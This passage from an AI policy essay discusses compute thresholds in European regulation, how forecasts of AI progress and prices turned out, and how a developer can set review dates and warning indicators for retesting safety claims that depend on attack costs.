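Better algorithms weaken the proxy even without longer reasoning. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scored about 126 in its first version. Kimi K2.5 took about a quarter as much and scored 148. GPT-4 is over the European threshold and Kimi K2.5 is under it. (The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so the law doesn't depend on this number alone.)

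A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but the threshold would soon cover many harmless models. Caparelli Piochi would keep thresholds and add two requirements that bear on resource assumptions. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget that users can set for one call, and evaluators would run dangerous-capability tests at that budget. This works for a service that the provider controls. With an open-weight model, the user sets the budget, so the developer can only describe in the model's documentation how performance changes with compute.

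### How forecasts have turned out

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. In 2025, it found that both groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had on average given the actual outcome a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

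In a similar comparison for biology, the institute asked experts when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and most thought it would happen after 2030. Tests with SecureBio then indicated that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already did. The experts also thought that such a model would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. Nobody can check that forecast, because a year without such an epidemic is likely at either probability.

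Forecasts of practical results have erred in the other direction. In the Active Site trial, the number of novices with AI models who completed the core laboratory sequence was about a fifth of the median forecast. Models reached expert scores on written questions sooner than expected, but they helped beginners in a laboratory less than expected. A forecaster who moved the expected date of a biological danger five years earlier based only on the written test would have overcorrected.

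Extrapolation can also overestimate how fast prices will fall. In Zhu's index, the log price fell by 0.81 over the eleven months to December 2025. At that rate, prices would have fallen about another 40% by July 2026. The index instead rose by about 5%, with an interval that excludes a fall close to 40%. Half of the earlier decline had come in two months, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano appeared, and no comparable group of models arrived in early 2026. Epoch AI noted in May that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, which would tend to hold prices up.

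These few cases don't establish how often forecasters predict progress too early or too late. They also aren't independent, because people who underestimate progress on one benchmark will probably underestimate it on others for the same reason. The cases do suggest making separate forecasts for when a model passes a test, when an actor can afford to run it, and when the actor gets a practical result, so that an error in one doesn't automatically carry over to the others.

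### Setting a review date

A claim that depends on a resource limit should include a date for rechecking that limit. Suppose that in January 2027 a developer finds that an attack costs $100,000 per success, while the actor it is concerned about could spend $1,000. If the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 50 each year, the attack becomes affordable between March 2028 and late 2029. If retesting takes two months and adding new safeguards takes another three, the developer should start retesting by October 2027, five months before the earliest date.

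It could also give each rate a probability. If it puts 25% on d = 5, 50% on d = 10 and 25% on d = 50, there is a 25% chance that the actor can afford the attack by the spring of 2028 and a 75% chance by January 2029. A developer willing to accept a 25% chance could wait for the later review, though it probably shouldn't if the attack would be on a hospital.

The access part of the claim needs an earlier date. A comparable open-weight model could appear within four to seven months, so a developer that also relies on its control of accounts should check for one from May 2027 onward.

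Some signs should prompt the developer to retest earlier than planned. The developer has to choose these signs in advance and make sure someone can observe them, as intelligence analysts do with warning indicators.

| Observation | Level that triggers a retest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per success on the same attack | Below $14,000 after six months | The cost is falling faster than d = 50 |
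| Open-weight models | One matches the tested model on private hacking tasks | Closing accounts no longer stops the actor |
| Elicitation | A new scaffold or training method doubles the success rate | The cost per success may halve |
| Access | The weights leak, or the company drops identity checks | More actors can use the model |
| Budgets | Similar actors start to spend $10,000 | At d = 10, the wait falls from two years to one |

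The developer should also decide what evidence would justify relaxing its precautions. If an attack still costs more than $45,000 per success after six months, its cost is falling more slowly than it would at d = 5. The developer could then postpone the price review and lift restrictions it had imposed only in case the attack became cheap sooner. It should first check that its own testers aren't the reason for the high cost, for instance because they are still using last year's scaffold.
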